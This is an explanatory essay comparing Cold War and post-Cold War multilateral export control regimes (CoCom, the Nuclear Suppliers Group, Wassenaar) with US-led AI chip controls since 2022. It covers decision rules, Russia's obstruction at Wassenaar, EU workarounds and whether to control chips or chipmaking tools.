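# Multilateral export control regimes from CoCom to Wassenaar as precedents for AI chip controls

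## What export control regimes are and which ones are compared

Export controls are laws that require a firm to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. An export control regime is an arrangement in which several governments agree to restrict the same things. The United States and its allies ran the first peacetime regime, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), against the Soviet Union and other communist states from 1949 to 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers arms and advanced technology. Since October 2022, the United States has led a new set of controls that aim to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The older regimes offer more than seventy years of experience with the same tasks of writing control lists, licensing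 sales, catching smugglers and maintaining allies' cooperation, although none of them dealt with anything quite like an AI chip.

### Licences, control lists and dual-use items

A government that wants to restrict exports usually starts with a control list, which names the items that may not go to certain destinations without a licence, or permission for a particular export. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes the ordinary procedure, in which the exporter applies and national licensing officers review the application with advice from other parts of the government. They ask whether the item suits the buyer's declared purpose, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing, and whether the buyer's country could stop the item from being passed on to someone else. Most regimes also have a "catch-all" clause, which lets officials stop an unlisted item if they have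 reason to think it is meant for a weapons programme.

Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to list than tanks and missiles. The NSG's dual-use list includes certain valves, pumps and lasers, as well as radiation-shielding windows, which both ordinary laboratories and weapons laboratories need for handling radioactive material. AI chips are also dual-use, since the same processor can run a commercial chatbot or a military targeting system. The people who draft the lists therefore add technical detail to each entry so that it covers the advanced version of a product but not the common one. When this is done well, the controls affect little trade. Reitmann reports that export controls covered about 2% of the European Union's exports in 2022, and that governments refused 0.04%.

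### Why one supplier's refusal is not enough

Refusing a licence keeps an item from a buyer only if nobody else will sell it. This problem is called foreign availability, meaning that the target can buy an equivalent item from a supplier outside the regime. It mattered little just after the Second World War, when the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some, but it mattered more as other countries rebuilt their industries. By 1969, American law required the President to consider whether a good was available elsewhere before controlling it, according to Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), a study for the US Congress. Even if no other country makes an item, a friendly country that imports it can resell it to the target.

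Nuclear suppliers worried that a determined buyer would "shop around", in Reitmann's phrase, until some government approved the export. So NSG members tell one another which dual-use exports they have refused, and a government that receives the same request consults the one that refused it.

Casey adds that controls on something available elsewhere are less effective but may still have some effect, because a smaller pool of sellers can raise the price the target pays.

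The other reason for countries to act together is cost. If one country controls an item alone, its firms lose sales to foreign competitors, and customers start to see those firms as unreliable. A 2007 US Defense Department study found that American controls had helped create foreign competition in the space industry, although other analysts dispute this. Good estimates of the losses are scarce. Casey cites an earlier survey that put the direct losses from US export controls between 0.007% and 0.2% of American GDP, which is too wide a range to be of much use, and longer-run losses are even harder to estimate.

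There is also a political benefit, because a government that can see what its neighbours refuse to sell has less reason to fear that they are quietly taking its customers.

### Four regimes

CoCom grew out of a list of goods to withhold from the East, which British and French officials proposed to other European governments in 1949. American officials preferred to let Europeans take the lead. By January 1950 nine Western countries had agreed on lists and set up a committee, which met in Paris. Japan, Australia and most of the rest of NATO joined later, bringing the final membership to seventeen. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 comparison of CoCom with the controls on China, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty. Members kept its existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists, partly because several European governments would have had trouble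 defending their membership at home. The lists included computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the allies saw little reason to continue, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States, so trade meant for peaceful purposes had contributed to a bomb. The group's own history, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), lists the seven governments that met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The Soviet Union therefore helped found the NSG while it was the main target of CoCom. The group published its guidelines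 in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. It added a dual-use list in 1992, after the discovery that Iraq had diverted imported dual-use goods to a secret weapons programme. It now has 48 participating governments, including China, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country revised its nuclear export regulations to match the guidelines after joining.

Wassenaar is CoCom's successor, at least chronologically. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, representatives of CoCom's seventeen members agreed in November 1993 to replace the committee with a new body and to keep using its control lists in the meantime. Russia joined before the founding. The new body started work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, including Russia and India but not China. It keeps one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, which covers electronics and computers, and it is not directed against any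 state. Casey thinks the word "successor" is misleading because Wassenaar resembles the NSG more than CoCom, and an American official likewise told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM."

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022 with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency of the US Commerce Department. They had no founding meeting and have no secretariat. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rule as covering advanced computing chips, chipmaking tools, and supercomputer and semiconductor end uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the groundwork to earlier restrictions on particular Chinese firms, above all the telecommunications company Huawei, and to BIS's decision in 2020 to widen the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends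 US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or tools. The United States later negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which adopted similar restrictions on chipmaking tools. Specialists use the term "plurilateral" for matching controls adopted by a small group of willing states, to distinguish them from those of large, open bodies such as Wassenaar.

The United States has since both loosened and tightened its rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its second-best one, the H200, to China. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*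 (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how a rule of 19 November 2026 tightened controls again. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. The firm still sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

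| | CoCom (1949–1994) | NSG (since 1975) | Wassenaar (since 1996) | Chip controls (since October 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states | No named state | No named state | China and some other destinations |
| Members | 17 at the end | 48, including Russia and China | 42, including Russia but not China | No formal membership; the United States, with Japan and the Netherlands on tools |
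| Legal form | Informal agreement, carried out through national law | Voluntary guidelines, carried out through national law | Voluntary commitments, carried out through national law | Binding national law, with US rules that reach foreign firms |
| Who decides on a sale | The exporter's government, with a veto for every member on the most sensitive items | The exporter's government | The exporter's government | BIS for items under US rules; Japan and the Netherlands for their own |
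| Goods covered | Arms, nuclear items and a wide range of dual-use goods | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and some remote computing |

CoCom is the closest precedent in purpose because it was the only older regime that aimed to hold back a named great power. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the two efforts "strikingly similar" because both involve an emerging peer competitor, an American technological lead, and a need for allied help. It also stresses that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is a central part of the world economy and that it poses a more diffuse threat to America's allies. The legal resemblance is weak. CoCom had little law of its own but did have a standing committee, which the chip controls lack despite having a great deal of American law behind them.

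### Where AI chips come from

The case for controlling AI chips rests on how few places can make them. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading AI chips sold outside China, using specialised software that also comes largely from American firms. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that more than 90% of the production of advanced logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, is on the island. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Most of that memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The factories depend on tools from a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. A government could therefore cut off supply at several points, but these lie in different countries, so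 Washington needs either the consent of those governments or a rule that binds their firms without it. China also has some leverage because it supplies gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it has restricted exports of such inputs in retaliation.

### What a regime can try to achieve

Governments sometimes control exports for reasons that have little to do with what the buyer obtains. Casey's examples include an American ban on shipping horses abroad for slaughter and controls meant mainly to signal disapproval. The regimes compared here are meant to affect what the buyer obtains, but their goals can still be rather different.

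The simplest aim is denial, which means the target never gets the item. Delay is a more modest aim, which assumes the target will eventually get it. A study of India's space programme, cited by Casey, concluded that a country willing to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will succeed in building what others refuse to sell it. A regime can also try to raise the target's costs by forcing it to pay smugglers, make do with worse equipment or develop substitutes. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries".

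Finally, suppliers can sell and attach conditions to use. The NSG largely works this way, and its main condition is international inspection. The January 2026 chip rule has a similar element. Its text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that the H200 decision carried a different condition, a payment to the US government. That payment does not govern how the buyer uses the chips.

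Much of the disagreement over whether controls "work" seems to come from treating these aims as one. If a Chinese laboratory obtains a few thousand smuggled chips, a year late and at twice the normal price, denial has failed, delay has partly succeeded, and the controls have raised costs as intended. American officials have rarely committed to one standard. The Congressional Research Service describes the chip controls as meant to restrict China's access, sustain the American lead and slow China's development of rival capabilities. The aims can also conflict, since every licensed sale, whatever its conditions, makes denial less complete.

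### Delaying a rival and slowing a technology

All four regimes hold back a target while the suppliers continue to advance, which is different from slowing a technology everywhere. If the suppliers reach some capability in year S and the target reaches it in year R, the suppliers' lead time is R − S years. Export controls try to increase R, but while the suppliers are ahead, the year the capability first exists anywhere is S.

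In a hypothetical case, the suppliers would reach a given capability in 2028 and the rival in 2030. Controls that delay the rival by three years would lengthen the lead from two years to five, but the capability would still first arrive in 2028. A general slowdown of three years would move the dates to 2031 and 2033 and leave the lead at two years.

Controls may also have some effect on S in practice. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by S&P Global, warns that lost sales to China can cut the revenue American companies reinvest in research. Suppliers would rather avoid this side effect. CoCom's members did not want to build slower computers for themselves. The NSG comes closest to restraining suppliers, because most of its members also import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. But it too limits the spread of a technology,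 and it leaves its nuclear-armed members free to improve their own weapons. Evidence that a regime delayed its target therefore does not show that governments can slow a technology they are themselves racing to develop.

The current debate over AI does combine the two ideas. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, describes a camp that includes the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of a hard line on China. They expect AI systems to become able to build their own successors without human help, and they consider this dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast frontier AI is developed. They think the United States can accept such limits only if controls slow China at the same time.

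The reasoning is coherent, but it depends on the leader choosing to use its lead to be cautious, which export controls don't require. The opposing camp, in which Rhodium places Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expects tighter controls to speed up the development of China's own chip industry. If that is right, R would eventually fall, and the leader would have less room to slow down.

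## Agreeing on rules: unanimity, national discretion and smaller groups

Governments that coordinate export controls must agree on which items to list and who may approve sales of listed items. CoCom's members decided both questions unanimously, at least for the most sensitive goods. Wassenaar's members also need unanimity to change their list, but each government decides for itself which sales to approve. For AI chips and chipmaking tools, the United States has mostly relied on plurilateral controls, which a few supplier governments can adopt without waiting for others.

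Requiring unanimous approval for sales gives each member the best protection against being undercut by the others, but governments will accept this rule only among partners they trust. National discretion places fewer demands on members, so a larger and more varied group can join, and dozens of countries write the same control list into law. A small group can act faster and needs only the countries that matter for a given product, but someone has to assemble it again for the next product.

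None of these arrangements is a treaty, so a regime's procedures are most of what holds it together.

### How CoCom decided

CoCom had two levels. A Consultative Group of senior officials was responsible for general policy but rarely met, so the Coordinating Committee itself did most of the work. Its national experts met regularly in Paris to exchange information and draft detailed lists of goods, and every member had to agree to each change to a list. The committee had no formal way to punish a government that failed to carry out a decision.

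CoCom's lists were secret, so scholars later had to reconstruct them by comparing the members' national lists. The secrecy let European governments deny taking part, which reduced the risk of Soviet retaliation.

For some listed goods, a member that wanted to sell to a communist country only had to notify the others. For the most advanced goods, it was expected to request a "general exception", which required unanimous consent, so any member could block the sale. Casey also describes a "no-undercut" rule, under which members could not license an export to a country if another member had already refused a licence for it. The United States' partners noticed that it requested more general exceptions than any other member and also vetoed more of them.

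Governments gave their competitors a veto over their own firms' sales partly because it was reassuring to see what their neighbours refused to sell. Casey quotes a 1992 history of CoCom by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who thought the Paris meetings let each West European government judge whether its own sacrifice was worthwhile.

The need for consensus also limited how strict the United States could make the controls. American officials often wanted something close to a total embargo. The Korean War led the Europeans to accept a broad embargo, but by the mid-1950s they had pressed the committee into releasing many goods. When the United States wanted stricter rules than the committee would accept, it sometimes negotiated outside it. From 1984 it agreed with Japan, and later with Canada, on matching limits for supercomputer exports that went beyond CoCom's.

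Unanimity preserves the status quo. In CoCom, a single member could keep a listed item banned or keep a newly invented product off the list and freely traded. This matters for AI chips because suppliers release new products every year or two.

### Why Wassenaar is weaker

Wassenaar's founding document, the *Initial Elements* of 1996, kept the unanimity rule for changes to the control lists but dropped it for individual sales. The plenary, a meeting of all members normally held once a year in Vienna, makes the group's decisions, and an Experts Group prepares changes to the lists. Under the arrangement, each member has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to allow or refuse an export. Members report their arms transfers every six months, along with their approvals and refusals of certain dual-use exports to countries outside the group, and some reports are due sooner. If one member refuses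 a sale, another can still approve it as long as it informs the group.

The United States had argued for stricter controls, but its allies' reason for accepting them was gone. Mastanduno predicted in 1992 that without "a perceived, direct military threat", little would sustain Western Europe's interest in the embargo. Many allies had come to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia and the other former Soviet states into the world economy. Some American officials wanted to merge all the export control regimes into one. This might have given the new body more political weight, but US agencies were reluctant to give up authority over their own areas.

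Russia's membership probably ruled out a veto on sales anyway. The Wassenaar Arrangement dates Russia's admission to September 1995, three months before governments agreed to establish the new body. Under CoCom's rules, Moscow and Washington could have blocked each other's sensitive exports, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that. Governments needed two attempts to agree even on the looser rules, because the first plenary, in April 1996, broke up without full agreement and resumed in July.

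At first, national discretion left members less freedom than the term suggests. Lynn Davis, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that every participating country had a policy of refusing arms and sensitive technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States had insisted on this as a condition of membership. If members could expect one another to refuse these countries, they did not need a veto to block such sales.

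In 2001 the US Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes, partly because it had no rule against undercutting. The criticism faded after the attacks of 11 September that year, when American attention turned to terrorist groups, against which a broad membership was more of an advantage.

### When a member is also a target

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most Wassenaar members wanted to keep advanced technology away from Russia, but Russia was also a member and had to consent to every change to the control lists. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists and has used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

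The other members cannot simply remove Russia. In *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024), William Reinsch and Altynay Junusova of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explain that Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and that any proposal to expel Russia would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. They also warn that an attempt could alienate other members and cause several to leave.

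It is difficult to measure how much Russia has blocked, because members keep their deliberations confidential and nobody publishes a count of failed proposals. The best official evidence is a memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which says that the international regimes made only a limited number of list changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. But Russia is not the only reason for delay. Reinsch and Junusova say that adding a new technology can take up to three years, and they also blame the unanimity rule and the single annual plenary.

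The members can still agree on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. These updates are useful and show that Russia does not block everything, but the statement mentions neither AI chips nor chipmaking tools. The next plenary was scheduled for December 2026.

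### Ways around the blockage

Because members could not add these items jointly, many began controlling them separately. France introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024. Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had all tightened or extended their controls by the end of October. Japan described its measures as a supplement to Wassenaar, and Britain said it wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system.

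The United States gave other countries an incentive to adopt matching controls. On 6 September 2024 BIS introduced controls on a set of emerging technologies, with a licence exception that lets exporters ship to countries with equivalent controls without applying for an individual licence. Reinsch and Junusova counted eleven eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, although not every country qualified for every technology. A government that matches the American controls gets easier trade with the United States, and no vote is needed. Washington had used a similar incentive in 2022, when it exempted countries with comparable controls on Russia and Belarus from some of its licensing requirements. Thirty-seven countries committed to such controls.

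Separate national lists work less well inside the European Union, because goods move freely between its member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that a company could move an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this problem. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the Commission publishes member states' national lists, and that other member states may then require a licence for the same items but do not have to.

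In 2025 the EU found a way to do this for all 27 members at once. Normally the Commission may add an item to the common EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in one of the international regimes. If Russia blocks an item at Wassenaar, there is no new Wassenaar commitment for the EU to copy. The member states therefore made their own commitments, informing the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all agreed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control certain additional items. The Commission treated this as legally sufficient and adopted the new list on 8 September. The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the notification.

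The 2025 update to the EU's dual-use control list was the first annual update to go beyond what the regimes had agreed, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a client note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as a response to risks on which EU governments could reach unanimity but the regimes could not.

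The Commission has since used the same method again. The additions it announced on 14 September 2026 include equipment for making and inspecting masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits onto silicon, and some advanced computing chips (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the trade software company AEB (*Check your material master*). In a report to the European Parliament and the Council (2026), the Commission also asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

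These measures get new items onto control lists without Russia's consent, but they do not give other countries a say in licensing decisions. A Dutch or Italian licensing officer still decides whether a particular sale goes ahead, much as under Wassenaar. The EU's method also still depends on unanimity, though within a group that excludes Russia.

The Pax Silica declaration, which the United States and a group of partners signed in December 2025 and enlarged in June 2026, does even less to govern exports. It is a political statement that commits its signatories to work together on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips, and on protecting sensitive technology. It does not create a common control list, require anyone to refuse a particular sale, or let one signatory block another's exports.

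### What bad timing costs

Small groups have trouble acting at the same time. The United States issued its October 2022 rule before it had an agreement on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers. An American official acknowledged a deal in January 2023. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls that March, five months after the American rule, and those controls took effect only later in the year.

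Chinese chipmakers used the interval to stockpile lithography systems. They knew from the American announcement which kinds of equipment would become hard to buy, and suppliers outside the United States could still deliver some of it. A factory that receives a lithography system the month before a ban can make chips with it for years, although it may later have trouble getting parts and repairs.

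Three of the five largest chip toolmakers are American. Their trade association, SEMI, told BIS in January 2023 that the United States risked losing its technological leadership without equivalent controls abroad. Until other countries adopted them, American companies could lose sales while China kept buying tools from foreign competitors.

CoCom's members decided on list changes together and in secret, so a buyer in Moscow could not read the new list in advance. Today's procedures are much more open, which benefits exporters and democratic oversight but also gives buyers notice. The EU published its planned additions more than nine weeks before the new licence requirements began in November 2026, largely because the Parliament and the member governments have two months to object.

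The simplest remedy is to negotiate first and announce together. This might have delayed the American rule of 2022, and allies might have kept stalling if the United States had not already acted. Casey notes that going first can encourage hesitant suppliers to follow. Still, for durable equipment that a buyer can order in bulk, waiting a few months for a joint announcement probably does less harm than a gap of a few months between a unilateral announcement and the allies' own controls.

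### Should there be a new CoCom?

Proposals for a new CoCom are almost as old as Wassenaar. In 1999, a US House committee called for "a new COCOM-like agreement", and critics replied that it was politically unworkable. The idea came back around 2020. In their May 2022 article "CoCom's Daughter", Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the US Commerce Department, and the researcher Emily Weinstein discussed calls for a new regime among the "techno-democracies". It would be the fifth, alongside those for nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms.

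Wolf, Weinstein and others who favour such a body argue, in Casey's account, that the existing regimes have a more basic problem than Russia. Their mandate is to stop the spread of particular weapons. A government has no obvious place to propose restricting a technology because it would broadly strengthen a rival's economy and armed forces, or because police could use it to track dissidents. Casey quotes a former official who calls the present system "too slow, too compromised, or too limited". A smaller group of like-minded countries could take up these wider aims and respond faster to events such as the invasion of Ukraine. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, made a similar case in 2023, though he said the older regimes still worked in their own areas.

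Wolf has also suggested a more modest use for small groups. He told a congressional commission in 2021 that the core Wassenaar countries could first agree among themselves on new kinds of items that should be controlled multilaterally. Controls would then still spread to a wider membership through Wassenaar.

There is also a legal argument for a standing body. Some countries' laws allow export controls only if they rest on an international effort, so a government may agree with Washington and still lack the power to act. The EU's manoeuvre in 2025, for example, depended entirely on whether the member states had made the right kind of commitment.

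In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Mastanduno are much more doubtful about what allies will accept. The United States has more at stake than its partners in the military competition with China, while countries in Europe and East Asia have more to lose from reduced trade. Lind and Mastanduno call the overlap between these interests "narrow and fragile". It holds as long as the controls stay selective and Washington does not punish allies for falling short. A new CoCom aimed at China would force these governments to choose sides openly, when many would prefer to restrict a few items and keep the rest of their trade. CSIS reports the same reluctance in Europe, where experts expect Beijing to treat an explicitly anti-Chinese body as a provocation.

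Controls on chipmaking tools give some support to this view. Japan and the Netherlands imposed them, but as of Casey's 2023 study neither had explicitly acknowledged coordinating with the United States. CoCom's European members had valued similar deniability. These two important allies were willing to act but apparently did not want to be seen joining an American campaign, which they could not have avoided in a public regime with a named target.

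However, Lind and Mastanduno's argument is a stronger objection to a public alliance than to regular meetings. CoCom itself began as an informal forum whose existence its members did not acknowledge. Officials from the main chip and tool suppliers could meet on a fixed schedule, agree on dates before announcing anything, and tell one another which licences they had refused, without a charter that names China. They would not have CoCom's veto, which no ally seems eager to revive, but they would regain much of the information that Mastanduno thought made the original committee worthwhile.

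A new body would also have to avoid damaging Wassenaar, whose list influences controls in countries outside the group. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members, and that many countries' domestic rules rely on the list. Taiwan is the most important of the three for AI chips. If the suppliers move their decisions on new technology to a smaller group, they will need Taiwan to follow that group's list too.

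## Choosing what to control: finished products or the means of making them

Governments that agree to restrict exports to a rival must also decide which stage of production to restrict. They can control finished products, such as computers and AI chips, or the tools, designs and know-how needed to make them. Restricting finished products denies the buyer something it could have used at once, though it may learn to make a substitute, while restricting the means of production does little at first but may leave the buyer struggling for years. Governments usually end up restricting both, which is one reason control lists get long.

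### The Bucy Report

A Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, made the classic case for focusing controls on the means of production. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is better known as the Bucy Report. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that "design and manufacturing know-how" mattered far more than anything else a communist country could buy.

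The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, were among the most effective, as were joint ventures and licences that came with extensive teaching. Product sales without operating or maintenance data ranked near the bottom, close to trade exhibits. The task force thought that engineers who took a product apart could rarely work out how to manufacture it. But a government that released know-how could never take it back, and the recipient could build on it.

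The report therefore gave priority to controlling packages of design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment, and products that came with sophisticated instruction in using or maintaining them. A keystone machine is the one specialized machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose equipment. Most other products could be sold freely unless they had direct military significance. The task force wanted to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list because officials were spending time on harmless sales that they needed for dangerous ones.

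Computers fit this argument badly. The report conceded that even commercial computers would give Soviet programmers and managers experience they could later use for military work. If so, selling a product can transfer know-how because people learn by using it. Engineers who train large AI models on imported chips presumably learn a good deal too.

### From a shorter list to 800 pages

Congress took up Bucy's approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Pentagon to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the list ran to 800 pages, that everything except its table of contents was secret, and that some critics called it the "Modern Technologies List". The Pentagon published a version in November 1984. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran, 1984)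 reported that this version had 20 categories of know-how and that its entries included artificial intelligence.

Bucy had proposed that the government control know-how tightly and lift controls on most products. The Pentagon produced the list of know-how, but the government did not shorten the product list. The Commerce and Defense Departments could agree on only selected parts of the new list to use in licensing. European and Japanese leaders doubted that the approach would work, but the analysis behind it helped American negotiators argue individual cases in CoCom.

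Export officials eventually stopped relying on the Militarily Critical Technologies List and consulted their own networks of experts instead. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), an audit for Congress, found more than 500 technical datasheets that officials considered outdated and too broad for export decisions. The Pentagon had stopped updating the list in 2011. Part of the problem was probably that know-how is hard to define precisely. A machine can be identified by its model number, but "semiconductor technology" covers thousands of skills, and an expert asked to name the critical ones has little reason to leave any out.

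### Four points of control over AI chips

The October 2022 rule covered AI chips and chipmaking tools from the start, and it also restricted know-how. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), John Krige and Mario Daniels point to the rule's limits on "US persons" (American citizens and permanent residents) who support advanced Chinese chip factories. The second Trump administration later negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining their machines at Chinese plants. Both measures fit Bucy's argument for controlling know-how.

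The United States has since added controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also broadly restricted chip design software for a few months in 2025. The four kinds of control work at different speeds.

| Control | What it denies | When it takes effect | How the target can replace the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Computing power for training and running AI models | Within months, as buyers try to expand | Smuggled or rented chips, larger numbers of weaker chips, domestic chips |
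| Chipmaking tools | The ability to make advanced chips in quantity | Over years, since installed machines keep working; sooner if servicing stops | Stockpiled machines, older machines used more intensively, domestic tools |
| Design software | The ability to design new advanced chips | With the next design; finished designs are unaffected | Old or pirated copies, domestic software |
| High-bandwidth memory | A part that domestic AI chips need | When stockpiles run out | Slower memory, smuggled parts, domestic production |

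James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, would keep the controls on chipmaking tools and drop most of those on chips. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, written during the Biden administration, he argues that the restrictions on tools "set China back years", while the restrictions on chips encouraged Beijing to subsidise its own industry. Chinese manufacturers would rather buy American chips, so selling to them takes business from Chinese suppliers.

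This is close to Bucy's position, and it is persuasive if the aim is to hold back China's chip industry but much weaker if the aim is to hold back Chinese AI. For a company that builds AI models, chips are the means of production and the model is the product. Lewis dismisses concern about AI chips as a misunderstanding of the technology, but developers of leading models need very large numbers of advanced chips. Tool controls alone would leave a Chinese developer free to buy those chips today.

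Chip controls alone, by contrast, would give Chinese chipmakers a home market without American competitors while letting them buy the best machines to supply it. Controlling both chips and the machines that make them therefore works better than controlling either alone, but it requires a longer control list and persuading more foreign governments.

One of Lewis's examples is also a warning about controlling tools. In the 1980s the United States put very tight controls on its machine-tool makers, and he says most of them went out of business, leaving the country reliant on foreign suppliers.

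Korean firms sell high-bandwidth memory as a finished product, which Chinese firms then use as a vital component in AI chips. American controls initially concentrated on logic chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the analyst Gregory Allen's observation that Chinese firms could therefore still buy "massive volumes" of the memory until December 2024. A Chinese designer that had found a factory to make its processors could buy the memory abroad.

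### Why lists grow

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why CoCom's list expanded, and they expect the chip controls to expand too. Civilian and military industry are hard to separate, so almost any advanced product can look strategic. American presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the goods. And members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to help the Soviet military, which made officials reluctant to approve or decontrol anything doubtful.

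All three played a part in the dispute over the world's largest truck plant, on the Kama River in the Soviet Union. The Nixon and Ford administrations had licensed an IBM computer and other American equipment for it. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that the government knew by 1977 that some of the plant's products were going to the Soviet military. In late 1979 a Commerce Department official, Lawrence Brady, told Congress that this violated export controls. The Secretary of Commerce disagreed, because the licences had set no conditions on how the Soviets used the plant's output.

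Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, and Kama trucks appeared there with them. President Carter then restricted parts for Kama's engine assembly lines, which stopped the American company Ingersoll-Rand from delivering an $8 million line. The Reagan administration extended the controls to a second truck maker, ZIL, and told Congress that the controls had greatly delayed Soviet engine production. Ingersoll-Rand testified that the Soviets had ordered a replacement from Comau, a division of Fiat. Both accounts may be true, since finding a new supplier takes time, but companies outside the United States could also supply truck engine lines.

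The dispute over personal computers lasted longer. In early 1984 the Pentagon wanted CoCom to control most recent models, including the IBM PC. *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers* (Seib and Lachica, 1984) reported that Pentagon officials argued the existing list was a decade old and let powerful small machines through. Critics asked how anyone could control a machine that a traveller could buy in a department store and carry to Moscow in a suitcase. The Pentagon replied that a few smuggled computers would do less harm than tens of thousands of legal ones.

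CoCom's members compromised that summer. Lachica (1985) reported in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.* that the Commerce Department then lifted controls on simple machines such as the Apple II. More powerful models stayed under control until July 1989, when the department found that buyers could get comparable ones from 11 countries. Factories in Soviet-bloc Hungary and Czechoslovakia were already assembling them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989), the United States had been the only CoCom member still objecting to their sale. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney still publicly opposed the change.

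A list can also cover more trade without new entries. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study, notes that civilian industry had overtaken the military in many advanced technologies, so the controls applied to a growing share of ordinary exports. The American list then had 240 entries, and nobody had completely overhauled it since the system began before the Second World War. The 1979 Act called for regular increases in the performance levels at which goods needed a licence, but the executive branch had not put this into practice by 1983.

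### The "small yard" since 2022

Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. The United States has widened the range of controlled technologies several times since October 2022.

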